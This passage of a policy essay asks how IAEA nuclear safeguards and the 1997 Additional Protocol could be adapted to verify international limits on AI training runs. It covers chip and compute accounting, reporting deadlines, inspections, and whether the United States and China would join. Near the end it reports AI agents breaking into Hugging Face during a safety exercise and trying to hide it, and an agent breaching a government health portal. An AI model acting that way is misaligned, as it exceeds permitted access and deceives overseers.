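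Governments don't always choose the Agency, even to verify nuclear treaties. In the 1990s some governments wanted the Agency to verify the treaty banning nuclear tests, but the negotiators created a separate organisation, also in Vienna, to run a network of monitoring stations.

The newest example is the memorandum that ended the fighting between the United States and Iran for a few weeks in 2026. Before the two sides signed it, Grossi said he would need his Board's permission if they asked for verification, according to The Korea Times. Afterwards he said that the memorandum "specifically indicates" that the Agency would supervise the nuclear part (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *IAEA chief says US-Iran deal grants agency access to Iranian nuclear sites*). The Agency had no role in the parts on sanctions, territorial integrity and freedom of navigation.

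All these tasks, including the ones that governments never carried out, concerned nuclear material, nuclear plants or nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that named the Agency would be the first to give it a verification task outside atomic energy. The treaty's parties could bind themselves to admit inspectors, but they could not change the Statute for Agency members that had not joined. If nearly all the members joined, the objection would lose most of its force, because few governments would be left to raise it. With only twenty or thirty parties, it would be a serious obstacle.

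The parties could at least avoid a dispute over funding, because the Statute allows the Agency to recover the cost of safeguards from the parties to an arrangement. A more cautious treaty would create its own small inspectorate and let it cooperate with the Agency. Article XVI allows the Board, with the General Conference's approval, to make agreements with organisations whose work is related to the Agency's. The new inspectorate could learn from the Agency how to train inspectors, seal equipment and protect confidential information, without anyone having to claim that AI is a branch of atomic energy.

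### Amending the Statute

An amendment would settle the legal question. Governments could add AI to Articles II and III.A.5 in a few words. They would also need to rewrite Article XII, which covers inspectors' rights over nuclear plants and material, and probably the rules on who sits on the Board. Not enough members have yet accepted the two amendments adopted in 1999, and neither is as controversial as this one would be.

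Amending the Statute could also damage the Agency's existing work. An amendment binds every member once it takes effect, so a government that disliked AI inspections could lawfully leave the Agency over it. That government's nuclear safeguards agreement, which depends on the NPT, would continue, but the government would no longer contribute to the budget that pays for the inspectors. Governments that value nuclear inspections would therefore have good reason to oppose the amendment even if they supported AI verification.

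### A protocol to another agreement

If the Statute can't stretch far enough to cover AI, governments could copy the protocol's legal form without using the Agency. The United Nations used this form for prisons in 2002, when the General Assembly adopted an optional protocol to the Convention against Torture. The protocol created an international committee that can visit prisons and police stations in the states that accept it, now more than 90. The committee's members can interview prisoners in private, whereas the Additional Protocol doesn't let nuclear inspectors interview engineers in private.

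The torture protocol met the same conditions as the nuclear one. The convention against torture was in force and already covered the subject, and states could consent to the protocol one by one. The convention had no suitable inspectorate, so governments created one in the protocol. The convention's ban on torture was also clear enough for visiting inspectors to recognise a breach.

The nearest equivalent for AI is a convention that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join. The parties meet in a conference and report to it on what they have done, but nobody has a right to inspect.

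A protocol could add inspections, and a state could accept the convention without accepting the protocol. But the convention's scope would limit what inspectors could check. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also leaves out most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so the training of a powerful model could fall outside it until the model is released. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies, which build most of the leading models.

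A protocol could override these limits among the states that accepted it, just as the Additional Protocol prevails over the safeguards agreement where the two conflict. But it would have to say which AI development it restricted as well as who could inspect it. The 1997 negotiators only had to write the inspection rules, because the NPT and the safeguards agreements already contained the restrictions. Such an AI protocol would be a new treaty attached to an old one for convenience. The old convention would help by supplying a meeting of the parties and some of the procedure, but governments would still have to negotiate the restrictions, which is the hardest part.

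Agreements on chip sales might make a better base. Wasil mentions a proposal called Chips for Peace, under which the United States and its allies would regulate their own most advanced AI development, share the benefits and control exports. If countries that make advanced chips sold them only to buyers that accepted checks, each sale could set specific terms, such as how many chips the buyer received, where it kept them and what it could use them for, and an inspector could check most of these.

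Nuclear safeguards grew in much the same way. In the 1950s the United States sold reactors under bilateral agreements that gave its own inspectors the right to visit, and in the 1960s it began handing those inspections to the IAEA. Comprehensive agreements followed in the 1970s and the Additional Protocol in 1997. Chip agreements would start with the same weakness as the early nuclear ones, because they would cover only what the supplier had sold. A country that made its own chips, or bought them from a seller that didn't require inspections, would have no agreement to which a protocol could be added.

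## What an AI verification protocol would have to say

If governments gave a new or existing body the legal authority to verify rules on AI, its lawyers would probably start by adapting the 1997 protocol, replacing terms such as "centrifuges" with "computer chips". Much of the wording would still apply, but several clauses depend on arrangements that exist only in the nuclear field.

An AI protocol would need a rule that inspectors can check. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the engineers they inspect. Nobody can check an AI system's abilities in that way, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues, so many proposals regulate computing power. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is a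 rough guide to how powerful the model will be, and a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that inspectors can visit.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement of this kind between the United States and China, with a rule definite enough to draft a protocol around. Each government would declare in advance any training run above a set number of operations, and neither would allow such a run without monitoring.

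### The missing accounts

The 1997 protocol added to a system of nuclear accounts that already worked, and the information it provides is useful largely because staff can compare it with what they already know. In the rotor-tube example, analysts noticed the unexplained tubes only because they knew how many the country's one enrichment plant needed.

AI has no such system. No treaty obliges governments to count their AI chips, so a new protocol would have no opening balance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation with some of the best public figures, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that something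 like a million chips would still be unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

Governments could keep accounts of chips in much the same way as accounts of plutonium. A company that starts the year with 80,000 chips, receives 30,000 and scraps 5,000 should have 105,000. If inspectors count 101,000, the company would have to explain the missing 4,000. Accounting for chips is easier than measuring plutonium in a processing plant, because chips are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly.

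But a correct count of chips doesn't show what their owner used them for, whereas a correct plutonium balance shows that none of the plutonium has gone into a bomb. The protocol would therefore also need to cover how the chips were used over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of its chips' work, inspectors check the entries, and the operator then has to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run.

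The margin for error in accounting for chip-hours is small. A run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, uses about 69 million chip-hours. A site with 200,000 such chips has about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year. If the operator could not explain 4 per cent of them, that would be enough to hide the whole run.

Inspectors could not account for the models themselves the way they account for uranium. When a plant ships uranium, its own stock falls by the same amount, so inspectors can compare the sender's and receiver's books. Copying a model leaves the original in place, and anyone with a copy can make more.

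An AI protocol therefore could not be a short addition like the 1997 text, which has 18 articles. It would have to include the kinds of basic duties that states accepted in the 1970s, such as keeping a national register, making an opening declaration and regularly reporting changes. Governments would have to accept both these duties and the kind added in 1997 at once, with no experience of the basic ones.

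### What governments would declare

The AI version of the expanded declaration could cover chips, data centres and large training runs.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country. She assessed how complex each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail, including the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material at a plant. Her AI equivalent is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems.

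She rates the feasibility of the hardware report as low because no international body has the power to demand it. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, and a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as high. Her ranking therefore partly reflects what people could do before any treaty exists. Giving a body a mandate would remove the main objection to the hardware report and make it the obvious place to start.

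New chips would be easier to declare than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. They think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared building. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

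The older safeguards agreement is a better model for reporting chip exports than the protocol. It requires a government to notify the Agency of most exports of nuclear material above one effective kilogram, normally at least two weeks before preparing them for shipment, and requires the receiving government to give notice of their arrival. If chip exports were reported quarterly, as exports are under the protocol, inspectors would get the reports after the chips were already in use. A chip clause should copy the older rule, so that inspectors receive notice from both the exporting and importing governments. It would work only if the governments of the chip-making countries joined. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that export controls are run by states, not the IAEA, and an AI body would depend on governments in the same way.

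Drafters would also have to set the size above which states must declare a data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, deal only with computing that needs thousands of advanced chips for several months, and suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. They want to avoid intruding on small businesses and consumer hardware. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could split one large run among several sites of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites.

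Both concerns are reasonable, and a definition can partly address each. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. A protocol could use this definition to make a company declare 20 sites of 5,000 chips each while exempting a university that owns one such site. A government determined to cheat could still hide common control behind separate companies.

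### A run that takes 29 days

Consider a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Under the nuclear protocol's yearly updates, a government would not have to report a run in January 2027 until May 2028, more than 15 months after it finished. The same cluster could complete six such runs in a row during the 180 days allowed for a first declaration.

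Even the reporting schedule for nuclear accounts, with reports due 30 days after the end of each month, would be too slow. A training run that started on the first day of a month could finish a month before the report was due. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

A useful reporting interval has to leave time for everything that must happen before anyone can stop the run. Suppose the government has two days to file its report after each period ends. The body's staff need four days to compare the report with other records and question the government. They give one day's notice of a visit, and the visit and analysis take three days. Other governments then need a week to decide what to do. These steps take 17 days, which leaves just under 12 for the reporting interval.

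So reports would have to be weekly. In the worst case, a run that began just after one report would stop after 24 days, with five-sixths of the training done. These assumptions are optimistic, given that Iran took seven months in 2020 to admit inspectors who were entitled to enter on a day's notice.

Reporting more often would help only a little. Even with daily reports, the body would stop the run only after 18 days, past the halfway point. To act earlier, it needs to know about the run before it starts. The 15 days needed for questions, notice, a visit and a decision could then pass before any training began. A duty to declare each large run 30 days ahead would leave some room for delay. Governments would still have to send weekly records from every large site, because a government that intended to cheat would not declare its run in advance.

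These intervals depend on the limit that governments choose. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for agreements or verification systems. Four set a ceiling on training, and the highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest.

| Limit on a training run | Time to reach it with 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 29 days |
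| 10²⁶ operations | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 289 days | 8 years |

A fixed reporting interval would soon be too long as companies built larger clusters. A better rule would set the interval at no more than a quarter of the time an operator's chips would need to reach the limit. That means a report about once a week for the cluster in the example, and every 17 hours for a million chips under the same limit. Reports would be useless in the second case, because the run would take three days and the procedure that follows a report takes 17 days. The body would instead need instruments that continuously record the chips' activity, or a rule that no large run may begin without its approval.

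Training may not be the right event to time. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, uses the nuclear term "breakout" for the time a government needs to turn what it has into a danger. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he writes that with AI this time could conceivably be hours or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months. If the short estimates are right, no system of reports and visits would be fast enough.

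### Notice and evidence that disappears

The 24 hours' notice in the nuclear protocol would be short enough for inspectors who want to count chips. The cluster in the example has 12,500 servers with eight chips each, and nobody could remove them all in a day.

It would not suit inspectors who want to know what the chips were doing, because the operator could stop the run and erase its records within minutes. The operator could also copy the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a fast but ordinary connection of 10 gigabits a second could send in less than half an hour. Unlike a warehouse that has held uranium, a chip keeps no comparable trace of its last job once its memory is cleared.

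To solve this, the protocol would have to require records to be made while the chips are running, in a form the operator cannot alter. A day's notice would then do little harm. Shortening the notice to two hours would not solve the problem, and inspectors could hardly arrive faster than that.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one possible source of such records. The method works at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would not have to trust a device inside every server. It provides evidence of how a known site used its computers, but it does not detect hidden sites.

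The Additional Protocol already has a suitable clause for sending such records. Article 14, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, requires a state to let the Agency transmit data from its cameras and measuring devices to headquarters, including from devices that no inspector is attending. This is a supporting clause about communications in the nuclear protocol, but it would be one of the most important clauses in an AI protocol.

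### The list that has to change

An AI body would need the IAEA Board's power to update technical lists without new consent from states, since manufacturers release new chips every year or two. The four-month delay before a change takes effect would have to be shorter, because the cluster in the example could complete four runs in that time.

Daley points out that better algorithms let developers get more from the same amount of computing, so a training run that complied with the limit could produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Some newer models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, with no new training run. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the limit to need lowering over time.

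But a body that could freely change the limit could decide most of what the treaty covered. Cutting it from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ operations would turn a rule for a few giant projects into one for any company with a few thousand chips. The nuclear rule on new materials, under which each state must accept any addition for itself, is a closer equivalent than the annexes.

Governments could compromise by fixing a range in the protocol, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, and letting the body move the limit within it. Moving it outside the range would need their consent again. This range would cover a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

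### Reasons for a visit

Copying the ban on checking the expanded declaration "mechanistically or systematically" would seriously weaken an AI protocol. Governments could accept the ban in the nuclear case because inspectors were already checking the nuclear accounts systematically under the older agreement. An AI body would have no older agreement, and systematic checks of the chip accounts would be its main work. The ban should apply only to descriptive information, such as what each building is for.

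Inspectors may visit any place on a declared nuclear site without suspecting anything, and this rule transfers easily to data centres. The nuclear test for undeclared places, "a question or inconsistency", is also a good one. Inspectors could ask about a warehouse if a manufacturer's records showed 20,000 chips going there and the government had declared none.

AI inspectors could not begin such a visit by wiping surfaces for samples, as nuclear inspectors do. The nearest substitutes are electricity records and satellite images, and both work only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with nothing unusual outside. An automated classifier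 they cite missed every data centre below 10 megawatts in its sample, although there were only four.

The number of places to check also grows quickly as the size threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Inspectors could ask questions about a thousand buildings, but hardly about 30,000. A government hiding its chips would also disguise the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone could rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

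For smaller sites, the body would depend on sales records and on people willing to talk. It could also use public information, as the Agency does. Krawec describes an Agency database that twice a day collects news reports, scientific papers and social media posts, which analysts then check by hand. An AI protocol should explicitly allow the body to base its questions on such material, because physical evidence will often be missing.

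### Whether inspectors can replace missing technology

The nuclear protocol lists what inspectors may do at each kind of place. Many of the best techniques an AI protocol could list do not exist yet, and the main studies differ on how much this matters.

Scher and Thiergart reviewed the literature, consulted experts and estimated how long each verification technique would take to develop. They examined how to find chips, check that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirm that a government's tests of a model are genuine. Most of the methods they describe need years of research, but they are hopeful because they think physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

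Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the IAEA uses, adapted it to AI and tested their ideas in 18 interviews with experts. They divide the problem into declared and undeclared computing, much as nuclear inspectors ask whether a declaration is correct and complete. They then describe six "layers" of checks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
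- sensors that measure such things as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

In their view, each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so several together would give a margin of safety. But cheats could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Checks that rely on people could begin with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. Their study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

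Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about chips that inspectors already know about. They argue that inspectors can have the power cut off if monitoring leaves doubts. This is technically true, but a government that wanted to use its chips for ordinary business would not sign a protocol that settled every doubt by shutting down a data centre.

Physical access works well as a substitute in the first of Scher and Thiergart's tasks. It works less well for determining what the chips are doing, because an inspector in the hall would see the same racks whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart admit that power readings would probably not distinguish the two if the operator tried to hide the difference.

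Their most useful idea for a drafter is to limit the connections between groups of chips, with fast links inside each group of 128 and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would hinder large training runs, in which chips constantly exchange data, but a finished model could still answer questions in text because that takes much less traffic. Inspectors could then check the cabling instead of the software. A protocol could offer fewer reports and visits to any data centre that accepted the slow links.

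### Shielding weights and trade secrets

Managed access works in a centrifuge workshop because staff can cover a control panel while inspectors examine the shipping records. In a data centre, inspectors may need to examine the secrets themselves, because confirming that a company trained the model it declared may require access to its code, data and weights. This is riskier than letting them glimpse a centrifuge, because anyone who copies the weights has the finished model and doesn't need to build it.

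The older safeguards agreement partly addresses this by letting inspectors study plant designs that a government considers especially sensitive on its premises, without taking the documents away. An AI protocol could make this the rule for model weights, so that the body never held a copy. The nuclear ban on passing a state's information to other governments would also carry over, although it allows staff to share some details with the Board. An AI body's board should probably receive only the conclusions, because its members could include the inspected company's foreign competitors.

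Inspectors who could not take the model weights away would still need to test them. One method is to rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Chips that run only code approved by both sides might serve the same purpose, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing ones could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

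Daley thinks the problem is larger than any single leak. Frequent reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and better AI would extract more from the same reports. A government that feared this would supply less information, so other governments would have more doubts and demand more access, which would increase the fear. The weekly reports that the 29-day run requires would make this worse by giving a rival 52 sets of figures a year instead of one.

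Daley compares this with the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. He proposes designing each check so that the inspected party can see exactly what information leaves the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six small verification tasks, but Daley accepts that this does not show the approach would work against a hostile government.

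Drafters can reduce the conflict by requiring less information in each report. A weekly report could contain only the total chip-hours and a signed statement that no run exceeded the limit, with the detailed records sealed at the site until a question arose. That would give a rival much less to analyse, but inspectors would be slower to notice a false statement.

### Duties on private firms

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, lists the large role of private actors among the common objections to an "IAEA for AI". The 1997 protocol had to deal with private firms at the edges of the nuclear industry, but an AI protocol would have to focus on them because companies train most of the leading models.

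The phrase "every reasonable effort" would therefore create a serious loophole if drafters applied it to training runs, because a government could say that it had asked its largest AI company for a declaration and the company had declined. The nuclear protocol's rule on listed manufacturing is a better model, since it requires a government to declare the work even when a private firm does it. An AI protocol should extend that rule to chips, data centres and large training runs, and should make access to them unconditional. Governments would need to have the necessary laws in place before the protocol took effect.

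Those laws can also slow inspectors down. Under the American statute on the nuclear protocol, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the government must give the owner or occupant written notice before a visit. It must give that notice as soon as possible, and can post it at the location if it cannot deliver it. This rule protects the owner's rights and does little harm to an inspection when the evidence is uranium, but when the evidence is on computers, it gives the owner time to erase the records unless the protocol has already secured them.

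Cloud computing adds a difficulty that nuclear drafters did not face, because the company that owns a data centre often rents its chips to others and may not know what they are doing. A protocol could oblige owners to identify large customers, a measure that Koopmanschap and Barten found in only two of the eight proposals. The customer may also be in another country. The older safeguards agreement covers activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. If an AI protocol used the same wording, both governments would have to declare the customer's run, and inspectors could compare the two declarations.

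Finally, the AI text would have to treat staff differently. Because computing leaves little physical evidence, an AI protocol should add a right to interview named engineers without company or state officials present, and should protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues caution that the value of such reports depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Knowledge of a run on 100,000 chips would be hard to limit to a small group, but a government could choose loyal people to work on it.

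## Whether the states that matter for AI would sign

An AI protocol would bind only the governments that accepted it. The total of 144 nuclear protocols is impressive because it includes most countries with nuclear plants. An AI protocol could collect as many signatures and still leave most work on advanced models uninspected if the two countries that do most of that work did not sign.

### How few countries hold the capacity

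Epoch AI has catalogued several hundred large AI computing clusters. In early 2025, about 75 per cent of their combined performance was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. These shares are old, and they are rough because the catalogue covered at most a fifth of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have reasons not to publicise their clusters. If they are about right, a protocol signed by every country except those two would cover about a tenth of the computing power. If the two countries' combined share were actually 80 per cent, it would cover a fifth.

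The leading developers are just as concentrated. The American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Most of their closest rivals are Chinese. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

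The states with most of the computing were missing from the launch of a recent appeal for control of frontier AI. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. At the launch they had the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, Britain or France (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). On Epoch's figures, all 20 countries together have at most a tenth of the computing.

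Scher and Thiergart note that the concentration of AI computing also reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The IAEA has needed well over a hundred signatures to reach its present coverage, while two would cover most of the world's AI computing, though no other state's signature could replace either of those.

A few other countries matter because they make the equipment. The Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML, endorsed the call. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, is not a UN member and could not easily join a UN scheme. However, the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants even though Taiwan is not a member, so governments could probably make a similar arrangement for AI if China did not object.

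### Letting willing countries start

The main attraction of an opt-in protocol is that outsiders can't veto it. Canada could invite inspectors in even if the United States and China objected, as long as the body in charge could approve agreements by majority vote, as the IAEA's Board does.

Inspectors would then be visiting countries with little AI activity, as critics can point out, but they would gain useful experience there. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods need years of research, and Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the equipment among the work still to do. Countries with modest data centres could host that work now. If the American and Chinese governments later wanted to check on each other, trained inspectors and tested equipment would already be available. Trials in friendly countries reveal little about how well inspections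 would work against a government determined to cheat, as the Agency's own trials in the 1990s showed, though hiring people to try to defeat the equipment could make up for some of that.

A common protocol would also limit the special deals that already shape access to advanced AI. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, notes that the American and British governments test leading models under voluntary agreements with the companies, and asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance. In 2026 the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let about a hundred American institutions use the model, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington. Under a common protocol, every member could receive the same findings on the same terms.

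The nuclear precedent is discouraging because the five nuclear-weapon states chose which of the Additional Protocol's measures to accept. The United States and China would have at least as much bargaining power over an AI protocol, since inspections would achieve little without them. They might negotiate changes to a standard text, but anyone could compare a country's protocol with that text and easily see each exemption.

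### Why the opt-in form may fail for AI

Exemptions would do far more damage to AI verification than they do to nuclear safeguards. The Agency lost little when Russia and China refused complementary access, because its inspectors were looking for secret programmes elsewhere. AI inspectors would mainly want to inspect the countries most able to build dangerous systems, so verification would achieve much less if those countries stayed out.

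A partial exemption, like the American one for national security, might be tolerable, because an AI protocol with one could still give inspectors access to the commercial data centres where companies train most of their models. But a government that wanted to hide a training run could turn it into a defence project, and would be more tempted to do so as models became more useful to armies.

A state loses little by refusing the Additional Protocol, but it might gain by refusing an AI agreement. Brazil gains no military advantage when Japan accepts inspections. But if an AI agreement slowed its members down, a country outside it could take the lead. Baker and colleagues warn that a country that restrains itself alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) starts from the same problem. Sam Altman,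 the head of OpenAI, raised a similar concern when he told staff in October that the company could not let itself fall behind while it waited for others to agree, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), which relays a report in The Information.

This objection applies more to limits on AI than to inspections. A protocol that only required governments to declare their chips and large training runs would not slow anyone down, and it might calm the race a little by showing each side what the other had. The declarations would still reveal something to a rival, as Daley warned, but a government would risk much less by accepting them than by accepting a ceiling on training. That makes declarations the more promising place to start.

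Acceptance can also lapse, as it did twice in Iran. Ratification would protect an AI protocol less than a nuclear one, because AI has no treaty that governments value as much as the NPT. If an AI protocol copied the NPT's three months' notice of withdrawal, a government could give notice, wait three months and then complete the 29-day training run from the earlier example. It would have the finished model about four months after giving notice. A two-year notice period would give other governments more time to respond, but fewer governments would sign.

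Wasil offers the best reply to this worry. He thinks it is unrealistic to expect constant compliance with any agreement, and says the goal should be to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI, not to delay the technology forever. An agreement that held for ten years and then collapsed could still serve that purpose.

Compulsory inspections have not been much better at restraining powerful governments and their allies. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must accept inspections, including "challenge" inspections at short notice. In 2021 the organisation that runs them suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the convention, but Russia protected Syria from stricter Security Council measures. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the organisation's governing council and faced American sanctions,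 but Wasil notes that no official investigation followed.

These cases suggest that enforcement depends on what powerful governments will tolerate, whatever the legal form. The compulsory treaty still has an advantage, because other governments could punish Syria for breaking a rule, while a government that declines an optional protocol has not broken one.

### What could make a government sign

Baker and colleagues suggest looser export controls as one inducement to sign. They argue that if inspectors could verify how buyers used advanced AI chips, companies could sell more of them without weakening American security. The United States restricts exports of these chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. The Chips for Peace proposal would also use export controls. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, thinks both parties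 in Congress would support tighter controls on China and more action against smuggling (Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). He expects that to strengthen the American position if Washington ever seeks an AI treaty.

Nuclear suppliers have had mixed success in making sales conditional on accepting the Additional Protocol. The condition worked best on buyers in a hurry, and the United States dropped it when Saudi Arabia held out. No chip exporter appears to have required buyers to accept international inspections, so there is no direct evidence of whether this would work for AI.

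Chip sales would also provide little leverage over the states that matter most for AI. Countries that buy chips might sign, but the United States controls much of the supply and China is trying to build its own. Scher and Thiergart point out that if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, the United States could govern advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while, and would not need an agreement. More effective controls would therefore give it less reason to accept inspectors itself.

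Access to markets could also induce states to sign. In 2023 the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether a country regulated AI to an agreed standard. Its members would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries without a certificate. Aviation provides some evidence that such pressure works. When American regulators decided in 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico satisfied the regulators in 2023.

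Mexico needed the American market more than American passengers needed new Mexican flights. By contrast, a group of countries without leading AI models that restricted access to its market would cut itself off from the products it most wanted. The European Union is the largest market that might try this, but it doesn't seem interested. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

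Governments could also make their commitments together, so that nobody had to go first. The five nuclear-weapon states announced their measures together in May 1997, but their protocols took between five and twelve years to enter into force. A stricter arrangement would keep the protocol from taking effect for anyone until certain countries had ratified it. The EU's joint nuclear protocol worked this way and took more than five years to enter into force.

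For the United States and China, such a clause would ease the fear of being the only one to hold back. It would also give each a veto over the other's entry, so the opt-in form would lose its main advantage for the two signatures that matter most. A compromise would link only those two countries' protocols and let others take effect at once. No government or company appears to have proposed such a clause for AI. A commentary in Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz* makes a similar argument, that a pause in development would be fair only if participation were compulsory and verifiable for everyone.

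A disaster could change governments' minds faster than any of these. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that a grave enough threat can make rivals cooperate quickly. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme also persuaded governments to support stronger inspections, although Iraq had not used a nuclear weapon.

The shocks of 2026 have been smaller. In July, according to VOA, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported that Stubb and Støre cited the Hugging Face attack when they launched their call. So far these incidents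 have led to appeals and a plan for a warning channel, but no inspections.

### How long it would take

The first inspection team reached Iraq in mid-May 1991, and the Board approved the model protocol six years later, on 15 May 1997.

| Event | Time since the first team reached Iraq |
|---|---|
| Board approves the model text, May 1997 | 6 years |
| First protocol takes effect (Australia), December 1997 | 6½ years |
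| First nuclear-weapon state's protocol takes effect (China), March 2002 | Almost 11 years |
| Half of the 2025 total in force, 2007 | 16 years |
| American protocol takes effect, January 2009 | 17½ years |
| 144 protocols in force, June 2025 | 34 years |

AI has been moving much faster than that. AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's software in early 2025 and more than 80 per cent by the summer of 2026, according to the Berliner Zeitung commentary. These figures cover only one company and measure AI's share of the code, not its capability. But the change took about a year and a half. The same length of time after Blix first told the Board that inspectors needed more information, governments were still discussing an expert group's recommendations, and the Secretariat had not yet launched Programme 93+2.

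A slow negotiation could leave a protocol's limit on the size of training runs out of date before anyone signs it. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At a fourfold rate, the largest run would be about 4,000 times bigger after six years of talks. Even if growth slowed to a doubling each year, it would be 64 times bigger. Companies would have passed a limit that looked generous at the start long before any government could sign it, and other governments would have to ask them to give up models already in use.

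The process could take less than six years, however. Committee 24 agreed on the nuclear text less than ten months after it had a draft, and an AI committee could start with the nuclear protocol as a partial model. A government that wants a protocol can also move quickly. Australia's took effect less than twelve weeks after the Board approved it. The United States and China could bring a protocol into force within months if both wanted one, but in that time they would have to agree on which powers to grant, which took the nuclear negotiators years.

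### Where governments stood in late 2026

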